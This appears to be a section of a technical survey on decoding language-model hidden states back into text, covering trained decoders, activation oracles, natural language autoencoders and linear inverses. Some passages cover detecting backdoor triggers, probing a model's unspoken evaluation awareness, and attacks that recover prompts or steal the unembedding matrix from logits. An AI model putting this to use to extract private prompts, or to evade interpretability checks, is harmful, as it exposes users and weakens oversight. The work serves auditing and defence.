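Rep2Text, the decoder by Zhao and colleagues, reads only h, the state of the prompt's last token at one layer. Its adapter converts h into k vectors of the size that a second language model uses for its input tokens:

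u = GELU(W₁ LayerNorm(h) + b₁)

(m₁, …, m_k) = W₂u + b₂

x_i = LayerNorm(W_s h + g_i m_i)

The matrix W₂ produces one long vector. The adapter cuts this vector into k pieces and adds each piece to a copy of the original state, with a learned gate g_i that controls how much the piece contributes. W_s changes the width of the state if the two models differ in width, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoding model reads the k vectors as if they were tokens, then reads an instruction and writes the text.

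In most experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained only the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages, and left the decoding model unchanged, so these experiments show how much a small network can do to make one model's states readable to another. The adapter is nonlinear because of its GELU and normalisation. It has a linear path from h to the decoder's input, but they do not report how well that path works alone.

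ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2 measures it in pairs of neighbouring words. For 16-token passages and states from layer 10, text decoded from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 on ROUGE-1 and 0.28 on ROUGE-2, and text decoded from Mistral-7B scored 0.52 and 0.35. GPT-4.1-mini graded whether the topic was right, and its grades averaged 0.91 out of 1 for both models. A decoding model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion, so decoder capacity is probably not what limits recovery.

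Recovery got worse as prompts got longer. With a separate adapter for each length, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.6 for 8 tokens to about 0.3 for 64. Scores for topic and named entities fell much less. Errors typically changed the details of a text but kept its form. The decoder reconstructed the title "List of shipwrecks in September 1842" as "List of shipwrecks in January 1840", and an article about Wales in 1825 as one about Wales in 1840. The second reconstruction has a ROUGE-1 of 0.91, even though the year, the one fact that identifies the article, is wrong.

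Zhao and colleagues also trained adapters on six layers of the 32-layer Llama. ROUGE-L and the sentence-structure score peaked at layer 10, while ROUGE-1 and the entity score peaked at layer 15. The topic score changed little between layers 10 and 20. They conclude that later layers compress the details and keep the general topic. But last-token states stayed distinct through the final layer in the collision tests, so later layers may still contain the details in a form that is harder for this adapter to decode.

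Rep2Text also writes its answer in one pass. Vec2text recovered no passages exactly without its correction loop, so Rep2Text's figure of about one half is probably not a limit on what a last-token state reveals. An attacker with the model's weights could compute the state of each guess and feed its difference from the target state back to a corrector, as Vec2text does with embeddings.

Performance on unfamiliar text was uneven. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 100 short clinical notes and decoded them with the Wikipedia adapter. About 13% scored above the Wikipedia average. The decoder reproduced "A. Rogers, 71, admitted for pneumonia, stable vitals" word for word after some stray characters. For a note about an agitated 80-year-old with dementia, it returned the address of a medical website, which wasn't in the note, and "A 70-year-old man with a history of dementia". For "Pt denies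 pain, tolerating diet", it produced "2.5 kg" repeatedly.

### Sampling texts with a similar activation

A decoder can also be useful without recovering the original text. *InversionView*, by Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), trains a decoder to sample from the preimage of an activation, meaning the inputs that produce it. If no two prompts produce the same last-token state in a model, the exact preimage of such a state has only one member. The useful version includes all inputs whose activations are close to the target. The activation encodes what these inputs have in common, and the model has dropped or only weakly represents the information that varies between them. For example, if a model counts letters and the samples all have the same count but different letter orders, the activation probably encodes the count and not the order.

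Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, define the sampling distribution explicitly. The probability of an input x, given a target activation z*, is

P(x; z*) ∝ k(d(z(x), z*) / ε)

where z(x) is the activation that x produces, d is a distance, ε sets the margin, and k is a function that is large for small distances. For the activation of "John is a doctor", "Mary is a doctor" might get a high probability and "John hates apples" a low one. Nearly all random texts have distant activations, so sampling them and rejecting the failures would take far too long. Luo and colleagues instead fine-tune GPT-2 small on the kind of text they want to study, then train extra layers that steer its output according to z*. They add noise to the activations during this training, because otherwise the decoder memorises the one input that belongs to each activation.

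The feature consistency rate, used to test a hypothesis about an activation, is the probability that a sampled text has the same feature as the original. If nine of ten samples for a prompt have the same indirect object as the prompt, that prompt's rate is 0.9. The rate should be compared with a baseline, because a feature with two equally common values would score 0.5 even if the decoder ignored the activation.

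On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the five attention heads with the highest rates for the correct name were all name movers or heads that lower that name's score. The repeated name appeared in earlier heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found these heads by intervening on the model rather than by decoding, so the agreement is good evidence for the method. Only 3.5% of InverseScope's samples fell outside the allowed margin, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the most difficult head, the share was still 31.7%.

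Luo and colleagues then studied prompts that give Gemma-2-2B a few examples of translation before the word to be translated. The attention outputs began to encode the task around layer 13 and the word to be translated around layer 16. This would explain an earlier finding that patching a state into another prompt transfers the task only within a narrow range of layers, since later states already contain a specific word. The method works reliably only on inputs of a few tens of tokens. It also samples from one family of prompts at a time, so it can't reveal a feature that never varies within that family.

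### MAEM, a decoder trained on the model's own response

InversionView's decoder learns to reproduce the texts in its training set, even though other texts might match an activation as well. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a decoder directly on how well its text matches. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. It takes a direction v in the residual stream and writes a text x with the score

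s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the state at token t when the original, unmodified model reads x. The direction can be a hidden state, a steering vector, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

The MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, here Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers scale v to the length of the state at a placeholder token and add it there after the second layer. They first trained the copy on 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half paired a hidden state with the text leading up to it, and half paired an autoencoder direction with a text that strongly activates it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the MAEM wrote eight texts for each direction, the original model processed them, and the highest cosine over the last 16 tokens served as the reward. The training didn't require people or language models to label activations.

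Hidden states share a large common component, like the "cat" and "dog" embeddings in the earlier example, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtract the average state from both vectors before computing the cosine in their evaluation. In a test on 400 hidden states from layer 42, a single MAEM text had an average centred cosine of 0.80, the best of 64 had 0.87, and the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens had 0.60. The figures were slightly lower on a separate set of 486 states, at 0.76 to 0.85 for the MAEM and 0.57 for the corpus. Two methods that use gradients to optimise a string of tokens reached about 0.39 and 0.40 on a subset of these states, and took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as writing 64 MAEM texts.

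This training used only English web text, but the MAEM beat a search of the relevant corpus in 12 of 21 other languages and subject areas. The search did better in seven, including Hindi, Thai and two languages for formal proofs. In the proof languages, about a third of the target passages occurred word for word in the search corpus, which may partly explain why the search did better there. In Greek, a classifier recognised only 36% of the MAEM's best texts as Greek, so some of them may have matched the activation despite being in the wrong language.

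"Any direction" in the paper's title is too broad, since the average cosine for random directions was 0.05. Most directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions probably do not correspond to any text, and a method like this can only work on those that do.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a steering vector for each of 334 concepts by subtracting the average state of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. A language model then read eight MAEM texts for each vector and picked the concept from a list of ten. It chose correctly in 95.8% of cases, compared with 61.4% when it read texts from corpus search. With only one MAEM text, it chose correctly in 93.7%. For 119 vectors trained to give a model particular behaviours, accuracy was 83.7% with MAEM texts and 51.3% with texts from corpus search. These are strong results for naming an intervention, because the MAEM had not trained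 on steering vectors. However, they don't measure how well one could reconstruct the vector, and choosing from ten options is much easier than naming a concept without a list.

They also tested backdoors, which make a model produce a hidden payload when its input contains a trigger. Each backdoor was a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which compares its input with one "read" direction and, depending on the match, adds one "write" direction. When the trigger was a theme, such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts that the MAEM wrote from the read direction named it. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none did. The corresponding figures for corpus search were 49% and 5%. These figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better. An investigator who didn't know the trigger would have to read the texts for both signs, of which 35% named the theme. The write direction was easier to interpret.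 For the 32 adapters with thematic triggers, 85% of the texts contained a word from the payload, such as "rage" or "hate", compared with 21% for adapters with number triggers.

For 89% of 512 autoencoder features, at least one of eight texts activated the feature, while 6.5% of features stayed inactive for all 64 texts. Features related to a position in a list or table failed far more often than features related to a topic. The texts for one feature also resemble each other. When a language model described features from MAEM texts, its descriptions covered only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus passages. A researcher who reads only MAEM texts may therefore mistake a broad feature for a narrow one.

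### Describing an activation in words

Patchscopes, a 2024 method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses activation patching to get a text description of a hidden state. The researcher copies the state into a placeholder position in a new prompt designed to elicit a description, then lets the model continue, with no training needed. The weakness is that a state from a middle layer is unlike any vector the model has processed in that position.

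Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned with LoRA to answer questions about activations in its prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to test whether another copy of the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers gave the oracle a state from that copy, asked which it believed, and compared the logits of the two answers. They asked with the options in both orders because the oracle might favour the one mentioned last.

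*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing oracles invent details, give vague answers, and offer no way to verify that an answer reflects the activation. Bauer and colleagues built a better set of training conversations, supplied activations from several layers and positions at once, trained on text that the model itself had written, and added the activations at greater strength. The resulting oracle scored higher overall, followed instructions better, and was less vague and less likely to invent details. The new conversations contributed most. A negative answer is still hard to interpret, because an oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

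Natural language autoencoders, unlike oracles, don't depend on questions and answers that somebody has written. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, estimates h from z alone. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance between h and the estimate, the verbaliser by reinforcement learning and the reconstructor by ordinary regression.

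They report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance of states from their average)

A reconstructor that always returned the average state would score 0 on this measure. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.75, the typical error is half the typical distance between a state and the average, so the text leaves out a good deal of the state.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text with good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code, which the two copies could in principle still develop.

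The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, passed both versions to the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to the hidden state. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

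De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3.6-27B, in cases where the prompt never states the target concept. The first task uses passages, such as one about a shopper with a faulty cart in aisle six, where the target is "store". The second uses factual questions, such as one that refers to the animal on a state flag by a word that rhymes with its name, where the target is "bear". In the third, the prompt tells the model to mention or focus on a topic while writing an unrelated sentence. The table shows how often at least one of eight texts contained the target word.

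| Method | Theme of a passage | Missing link in a question | Topic from an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% | 38.1% |
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| Corpus search | 8.8% | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% | 4.8% |

The autoencoder's texts are about four times as long as the MAEM's, which gives them more chances to include the word. When a language model judged the texts, with a correction for chance matches, the gap on passages was no longer statistically significant, but the autoencoder kept its lead on the factual questions. The autoencoder did about as well as the MAEM on the steering vectors. The Jacobian lens, a derivative-based method covered in a later section, scored lower than both methods on the steering vectors and on most of these tasks.

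### Text from the decoder's own knowledge

All these decoders are fluent language models that may fill gaps with plausible text. Natural language autoencoders do this often. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Activation oracles have another weakness, because the question itself suggests an answer. In the same researchers' tests, simple wording changes shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%.

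A more basic objection is that a decoder can give a correct answer without reading that answer from the activation. Suppose a decoder receives the state after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and reports that the state represents France. The decoder may have recovered the words "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the country itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility. On common benchmarks for extracting features from activations, a language model given only the input text did as well as the decoders or better. Li and colleagues also propose a comparison in which one model reconstructs the input from an activation and another answers questions about the reconstruction. If this works as well as direct decoding, the benchmark can't show that the decoder reads anything beyond the input.

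This objection matters little for decoders whose purpose is to recover the prompt, but it matters when a researcher wants to know what the model has computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their quantitative tests, which they use only to compare autoencoders. Their steering experiments are better evidence because editing a description changed what the model did, but they support only the part of the description that was edited.

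One of their own results shows how hard the two sources are to separate. They examined a model that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in AI training. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder had not been trained on any such document. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the examined model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned about the study. The name may therefore have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, but it does matter for a claim about that activation. Oracles and MAEMs also start as copies of the model whose activations they read.

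### What a forward pass can and cannot check

De Schamphelaere and colleagues reply that a generated input, unlike a description, can be tested by running it through the original model and measuring how close the resulting activation is to the target. The measurement comes from the model under study, regardless of how the decoder produced the text. Vec2text uses the same check when it embeds each guess. A natural language autoencoder can check its descriptions only with its reconstructor, another trained network that may use information from its own training.

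The check shows that a text produces a similar activation, but not that it was the source. The state after a passage ending in "milk from different mothers contained" led the MAEM to write about mothers' guts containing different bacteria, with a centred cosine of 0.88. At that value, the part of the new state at right angles to the target is nearly half as long as the state itself, which is large enough to encode the difference between milk and guts. An exact match of the whole state would be strong evidence that the text was the original prompt, but a high cosine is not. Cosine also ignores length, so the check doesn't measure how strongly someone applied a steering vector.

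The score takes the highest cosine in the text, so only one token has to match. Later words cannot affect an earlier state, so everything after the best token is unverified. Earlier words may also be filler, which a researcher could check by deleting or replacing them and measuring the score again. Even when a text matches well, somebody still has to decide whether the mothers, the bacteria or the sentence structure made it match, and a set of similar examples makes that harder. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention such as patching.

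A decoder could also exploit the score by finding meaningless strings that align well, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out. They found that their texts were about as fluent as ordinary web text, but they note that nobody has tested how much longer a decoder can be trained on this objective without this happening.

The check is least informative when a decoder fails. The MAEM never named a three-digit trigger, yet the backdoors responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and to 0.1% of prompts with other codes. Since each adapter reads its input through a single direction, that direction must help to distinguish the right code from the others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that some directions carry too little information about the context in which they matter for any decoder to find it. Whatever the reason, a concept's absence from a decoder's output is not evidence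 that the activation lacks it.

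## Linear maps fitted from hidden states back to earlier ones

A fitted inverse, which uses the same matrix for every prompt, is the simplest trained decoder. It has no language model attached, so it cannot fill gaps with plausible text. It is also the most direct test of whether the residual stream can be inverted linearly. Few researchers have set out to run that test, and most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, such as checking whether a hidden state still identifies the token at its position.

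### Fitting the matrix and looking up the token

To fit the matrix, a researcher runs many prompts through the model and records pairs of vectors: the later state at a position, and the earlier state or input embedding at the same position. The later states become the rows of a matrix H and the earlier ones the rows of a matrix E. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimises

‖HW − E‖² + k‖W‖²

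The first term is the total squared error of the estimates. The second keeps the entries of W small, and the researcher sets its strength k by trying several values on held-out prompts. The minimum has an exact formula:

W = (HᵀH + kI)⁻¹HᵀE

Here ᵀ marks a transpose and I is the identity matrix. To decode a new state, one multiplies it by W and finds the token embedding closest to the result, usually by cosine similarity. States are rows here, so W is the transpose of the matrix A in the earlier definition of linear residual inversion. Subtracting the averages from H and E before fitting accounts for the constant b.

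Suppose the states are single numbers, and there are two training pairs, one with later state 2 and earlier state 1, the other with later state 4 and earlier state 2. Then HᵀH is 20 and HᵀE is 10, so W is 0.5 without a penalty and 10/25 = 0.4 with k = 5. The penalty worsens the fit to these two pairs, but it helps when the later states barely vary along some direction. If the squares of their components along that direction sum to 0.01, and the products of those components with the target happen to sum to 0.05, the weight without a penalty is 5, and the map magnifies any error in that direction fivefold. With k = 1, the weight is about 0.05.

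Ridge regression also limits where the estimates can point. *StateBridge* (2026), which describes a way for language-model agents to exchange hidden states, proves that every ridge estimate is a weighted sum of the training targets. For a new state h, the formula can be rearranged as

hW = hHᵀ(HHᵀ + kI)⁻¹E

so the weights depend on the dot products between h and the training states. If the training text contains only 1,000 different tokens and the model's width is 4,096, all estimates of input embeddings lie in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions, whatever the value of k. Seeing the same tokens again in new sentences doesn't enlarge it. A test on unseen sentences made of familiar words can therefore hide a weakness that would appear with rare names or code.

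### Recovering the final state from the logits

One inverse in a transformer is exactly linear and needs no training. Write U for the unembedding matrix, g for the final state after normalisation, and z for the logits, so that z = Ug. If no column of U is a combination of the others, which is called full column rank, least squares returns g exactly:

g = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀz

This is the ridge formula with k = 0, but the matrix comes from the model's weights. For example, suppose a model of width 2 has three tokens, whose rows in U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the logits are 3, 5 and 8. The first two logits give g = (3, 5), so the third is redundant.

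Most services that return numerical outputs give log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus a constant shared by all tokens. Nazir and colleagues cancel this constant by taking differences from the reference token described earlier. For a model of width D, D + 1 log-probabilities then determine the final state, provided the D-by-D matrix that links the differences to the state is invertible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an estimated width of about 4,600, an attacker needs about 4,600 values instead of all 100,277. Their decoder did better with a random set of D + 100 tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first D have almost linearly dependent embeddings.

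Near-dependence makes the inverse sensitive to error. If moving g along some direction changes the logits by only a hundredth of the distance moved, an error of 0.001 in the logits can become an error of 0.1 in g. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the singular values of the unembedding matrix, which determine this amplification for each direction, and uses their rate of decay to judge how many independent directions a model has for choosing tokens.

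An attacker who doesn't know U can learn part of it from the outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovers a model's width from logits alone, because all the logit vectors lie in a subspace whose dimension is the width. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the same attack recovers U up to a rotation, which cannot be found from logits. The attacker then knows every final state up to one shared rotation, which is enough to train a decoder. On a toy model, Khilar found that noise in the logits hardly affected the estimated width, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

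Exact recovery gives the normalised state g, not the state h that the last layer produced. RMSNorm removes the length of h, so h and 2h lead to the same logits, and LayerNorm also removes the mean. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, this loses only one degree of freedom with RMSNorm and two with LayerNorm. But a steering vector that only lengthens the final state doesn't change the logits, so it can't be detected from them.

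The linear structure also stops at this point, so getting from the final state back through the layers requires estimation. Khilar built a toy model in which inputs that vary in only 8 dimensions pass through an MLP with a residual connection. The resulting states span 40 dimensions, because the nonlinear MLP bends the 8-dimensional set of inputs into a curved surface. A purely linear analysis of the logits shows an ordinary 40-dimensional layer, with no sign of the bending.

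### Token identity in BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, fitted linear maps from hidden states to input vectors in BERT, a 12-layer model in which each position attends to the text on both sides. They passed 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, 21,723 tokens in all, through the model. For each layer, they used gradient descent to train a separate matrix, without a constant term, to predict the input vector at the same position. They kept the test sentences out of training. When they used cosine distance both as the training loss and to look up the nearest input vector, the map from the last layer identified 93% of tokens.

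The 93% figure comes from an easy version of the lookup, where the candidates were only the tokens of the same input, 58 on average. BERT's full vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. If each wrong candidate independently had the same probability of ranking above the right one, 93% accuracy with 57 wrong candidates would imply a probability of about 0.0013 for each. With 30,000 wrong candidates, about 38 would then rank above the right token. Real errors cluster in a few difficult cases, so accuracy over the whole vocabulary would probably be well above zero, but the 93% figure is not enough to estimate it.

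The targets also made the task easier. BERT's input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and an embedding that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to. A map can therefore find the right candidate by recovering the token's position rather than its identity. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, and infer that position can't fully explain the score. That inference is reasonable, but the score still doesn't separate recovery of position from recovery of identity.

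Their comparisons between methods are more informative, because these problems affect all the methods alike. Looking up the nearest input vector without a fitted map worked well up to about layer 4 and then got steadily worse. The later layers therefore change how the states represent their tokens, and a matrix can undo much of that change. A nonlinear network with 1,000 hidden units did about as well as the matrix when both used cosine distance. More data would probably not have helped the nonlinear network much, because its accuracy with squared distance at layer 11 rose only from 80% to 82% when the share of training data used increased from four fifths to all of it.

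The maps also worked on layers they had not been trained on, but mostly on earlier ones. The map trained on layer 12 identified 94% of tokens there and did even better on most earlier layers, while the map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% on layers 11 and 12. A plausible reason is that the layer-12 map was trained to pick out the token from everything that 12 layers have added, so it still works when less has been added. The layer-1 map was not trained to ignore what later layers add. Even the layer-11 map did much worse on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect that BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another, reshaped this last layer.

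In another experiment they trained maps from each layer to the one just before it, which is close to the problem of recovering an earlier state. Single layers changed the states so little that even the lookup without a fitted map did well, and the length of a state changed more than its direction. But the test was to choose the right state from a few dozen candidates, and a reconstruction with a large error still passes if the other candidates are further away. These results are therefore weak evidence about the relative error of the estimates.

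Input tokens remain identifiable from hidden states even though other tokens contribute much of each state. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each state. The token at a state's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total contribution after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor for 30% of states, yet the fitted map misidentified only 7% of tokens in the last layer. A linear map can evidently recover the original token even when other tokens contribute more to the state.

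### Searching the whole vocabulary in newer models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave the linear map a harder test. Their models include base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which attend only to earlier text, and models built to produce text embeddings. For each layer, they fitted a matrix and a constant vector, then used cosine similarity to compare the map's output with every row of the model's input embedding matrix. Llama has about 128,000 candidates, compared with 58 for BERT, and the embedding matrix of these models contains no position vectors that could reveal the answer.

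Rizwan and colleagues also trained the map to make the correct token likely, using a softmax to turn cosine similarities into probabilities. Ridge regression instead minimises the distance to the correct embedding, which can leave a wrong token slightly closer. They started from the identity matrix and penalised departures from it very lightly. This penalty pulls the estimate towards the unmodified state rather than towards zero, so the estimate doesn't have to stay in the span of the training embeddings. They trained on a few thousand 50-token sequences from Wikipedia articles.

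Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and fell to its lowest point at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. Rizwan and colleagues present the accuracies as curves, which show where token identity is hard to read, but they give no percentages in the text to compare with Brunner's 93% recovery rate.

The dip and later recovery probably mean that the middle layers hold the token in a form that a single matrix can't read. Later states at a position depend on earlier ones, and the model has no other copy of the input, so if the middle layers had erased the token, later layers could have restored it only from other positions. That would be difficult for a word that the context doesn't predict. The exact searches described earlier also support this interpretation, since Thomas and colleagues recovered every text from layer 16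 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

Rizwan and colleagues compared the dip with prompt entropy, which is low when the states of a prompt's tokens lie mostly along a few directions. Entropy also fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again, which is consistent with the model compressing its input and then expanding it. Compression doesn't fully explain the dip, though, because one embedding model with bidirectional attention had a similar dip while its entropy stayed roughly constant. The states often also did worse in the same layers on tasks that depend on meaning, such as retrieval and classification, so the model was not simply losing information about wording as it represented meaning better.

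BERT's accuracy declined with depth but didn't show this dip. The candidates and the training procedure differ, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. The models' training objectives are also a reason to expect different results. BERT learns to predict masked tokens, so its last layer has to output the token that belongs at each masked position. Llama and Gemma have to output the next token, so by the last layer the current token's identity is useful only to the extent that it helps predict the next one.

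Two studies that did not use a fitted map show how much the map contributes and how the lookup can fail. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states of a BERT film-review classifier with the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary. In the paper's example, the token nearest to the state at "ashamed" was still "ashamed" after layer 9, but "ashamed" fell to second place at layer 10 and out of the top five at layer 11. At the last layer, the nearest token was "scenery" for most of the tokens in the second half of the review.

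*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) used the same kind of lookup on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, but split the input text into single characters. The hidden states came to resemble the embeddings of the whole words the tokenizer would normally have produced, and the lookup found a substantial share of those words in all three models. This lets the model process the text as usual, but it causes errors in recovering the exact input, because the nearest embedding can belong to a word the model assembled rather than to the token it received.

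### Maps from earlier states to later ones

Researchers have studied linear maps between layers much more often in the forward direction. The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a hidden state from a middle layer and reads the result as a prediction of the next token. This skips the remaining layers, which amounts to using the identity as the forward map. In GPT-2, the predictions from middle layers were already sensible and usually improved with depth.

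GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so the logit lens can also be used to look up the input token. In the post, the top guesses almost never resembled the input, even after the first layer. But the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, much higher than a random token would. A rare word, "plasma", stayed near the top for many layers in a text that later repeated it. The hidden states therefore still held some information about the input token, although a lookup without a fitted map would rarely have returned it.

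The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the identity with a fitted matrix and constant for each layer, trained to make the lens's next-token probabilities match the model's final ones. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi et al., 2023) instead uses ordinary least squares to fit a matrix between every pair of layers. It fits these maps to the states at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tests them on 3,000 other sentences.

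In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the fitted maps predicted later states better than the unmodified earlier states did for every pair of layers. When Yom Din and colleagues mapped early states to the last layer, the most likely next token matched the model's top token 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens achieved. The maps use one position at a time, so they omit information that the skipped layers would add from the rest of the text. Replacing only the attention blocks with linear maps nevertheless did less harm than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation steps. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that attention has often made most of its contribution by the middle of the network.

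A good linear fit from earlier states to later ones doesn't guarantee a good fit in the other direction, so inverting the forward matrix may not recover the earlier states. Suppose an earlier state has two independent entries, (a, b), and the later state is (a, a). A matrix can predict the later state perfectly, but the later state determines only a and gives no information about b, so the matrix has no inverse.

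Even when an inverse exists, it is usually not the best backward map. Take a single number h with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the later state be

h′ = 2h + noise

where the noise is independent of h and has variance 4. The network is deterministic, so "noise" here stands for everything in the later state that h doesn't linearly predict, such as information from other positions and the nonlinear part of the MLP's output. Regressing h′ on h gives the slope 2, and inverting it gives 0.5. The best backward slope is the covariance of h and h′ divided by the variance of h′. The covariance is 2 and the variance is 4 + 4 = 8, so this slope is 0.25.

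| Estimate of h | Error | Variance of the error | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | −h | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5h′ (inverted forward map) | 0.5 × noise | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25h′ (backward regression) | −0.5h + 0.25 × noise | 0.5 | 50% |

The inverted map does no better than ignoring the later state. It gets the average size of h right but passes on half of the noise. The backward regression shrinks its estimates towards the average, which loses some accuracy on h but removes more of the noise. In a real hidden state, each direction needs a different amount of shrinkage. If the forward slope along one direction is only 0.1 and the noise has variance 0.04, inversion multiplies the noise by 10, giving an error variance of 4, four times that of guessing the average. Backward regression still recovers 20% of the variance.

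*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* describes an attempt to invert the 400-dimensional hidden states of a network trained to reverse sequences. The researchers approximated these states with a tensor product representation followed by a fitted linear projection. The representation encodes a sequence by multiplying a vector for each symbol with a vector for its position and adding up the products. The projection's pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix, recovered the representation from the projection's own output but not from the network's real hidden states, although the output and the real states were closely correlated. The projection did not have full rank, and the small mismatch between its output and the real states was enough to make the inversion fail. A fitted, regularised map recovered the representation approximately, but only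 with a well-chosen penalty.

Shrinkage can reduce accuracy when the goal is to recover a token. Cosine similarity ignores a uniform reduction in length, but ridge regression shrinks the unreliable directions more than the others, which changes the direction of the estimate. If the features that separate "cat" from "dog" lie along unreliable directions, the estimate for either word ends up near their average, and the lookup may return a third word close to it. The penalty that gives the lowest squared error may therefore differ from the one that gives the highest token accuracy.

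### One state and a long prompt

The maps discussed so far recover only the token at the state's own position. Recovering a whole prompt from one state is much harder for a linear map. Suppose the state has d entries and the prompt has T tokens, each with a d-dimensional embedding. The map then has to produce Td numbers from d. Its matrix has rank at most d, so apart from a constant shift, its outputs span at most d of the Td dimensions. If the model's vocabulary has more than d tokens, their embeddings normally vary in all d dimensions, so the possible prompts vary in all Td. No linear map can then exactly reproduce the embeddings of every T-token prompt when T is 2 or more.

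This holds even if the state determines the prompt, as the injectivity results suggest it usually does. Suppose there are two tokens with the embeddings 0 and 1, and the state after a two-token prompt is twice the first embedding plus the second. All four prompts have different states, and the best linear estimates of their embeddings are:

| Prompt | State | Estimate of the first token | Estimate of the second token |
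|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Rounding to the nearest embedding always gives the right first token but gives the wrong second token for the two middle prompts. A nonlinear decoder can recover the second token for every prompt, because that token is 1 exactly when the state is odd.

The rank limit rules out exact recovery of the embeddings, but a linear map with a lookup could in principle read a fairly long prompt from one state of a wide model. In the example, none of the estimates for the first token equals its embedding, but the lookup still succeeds because an estimate only has to be closer to the right embedding than to any other. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional state is the sum of the prompt's token embeddings, each rotated in a different random way. To read one token, a linear decoder undoes that token's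 rotation, and the other tokens then act as random noise spread over 4,096 dimensions. With random embeddings and a vocabulary of 128,000, this would recover most tokens of a prompt about a hundred tokens long.

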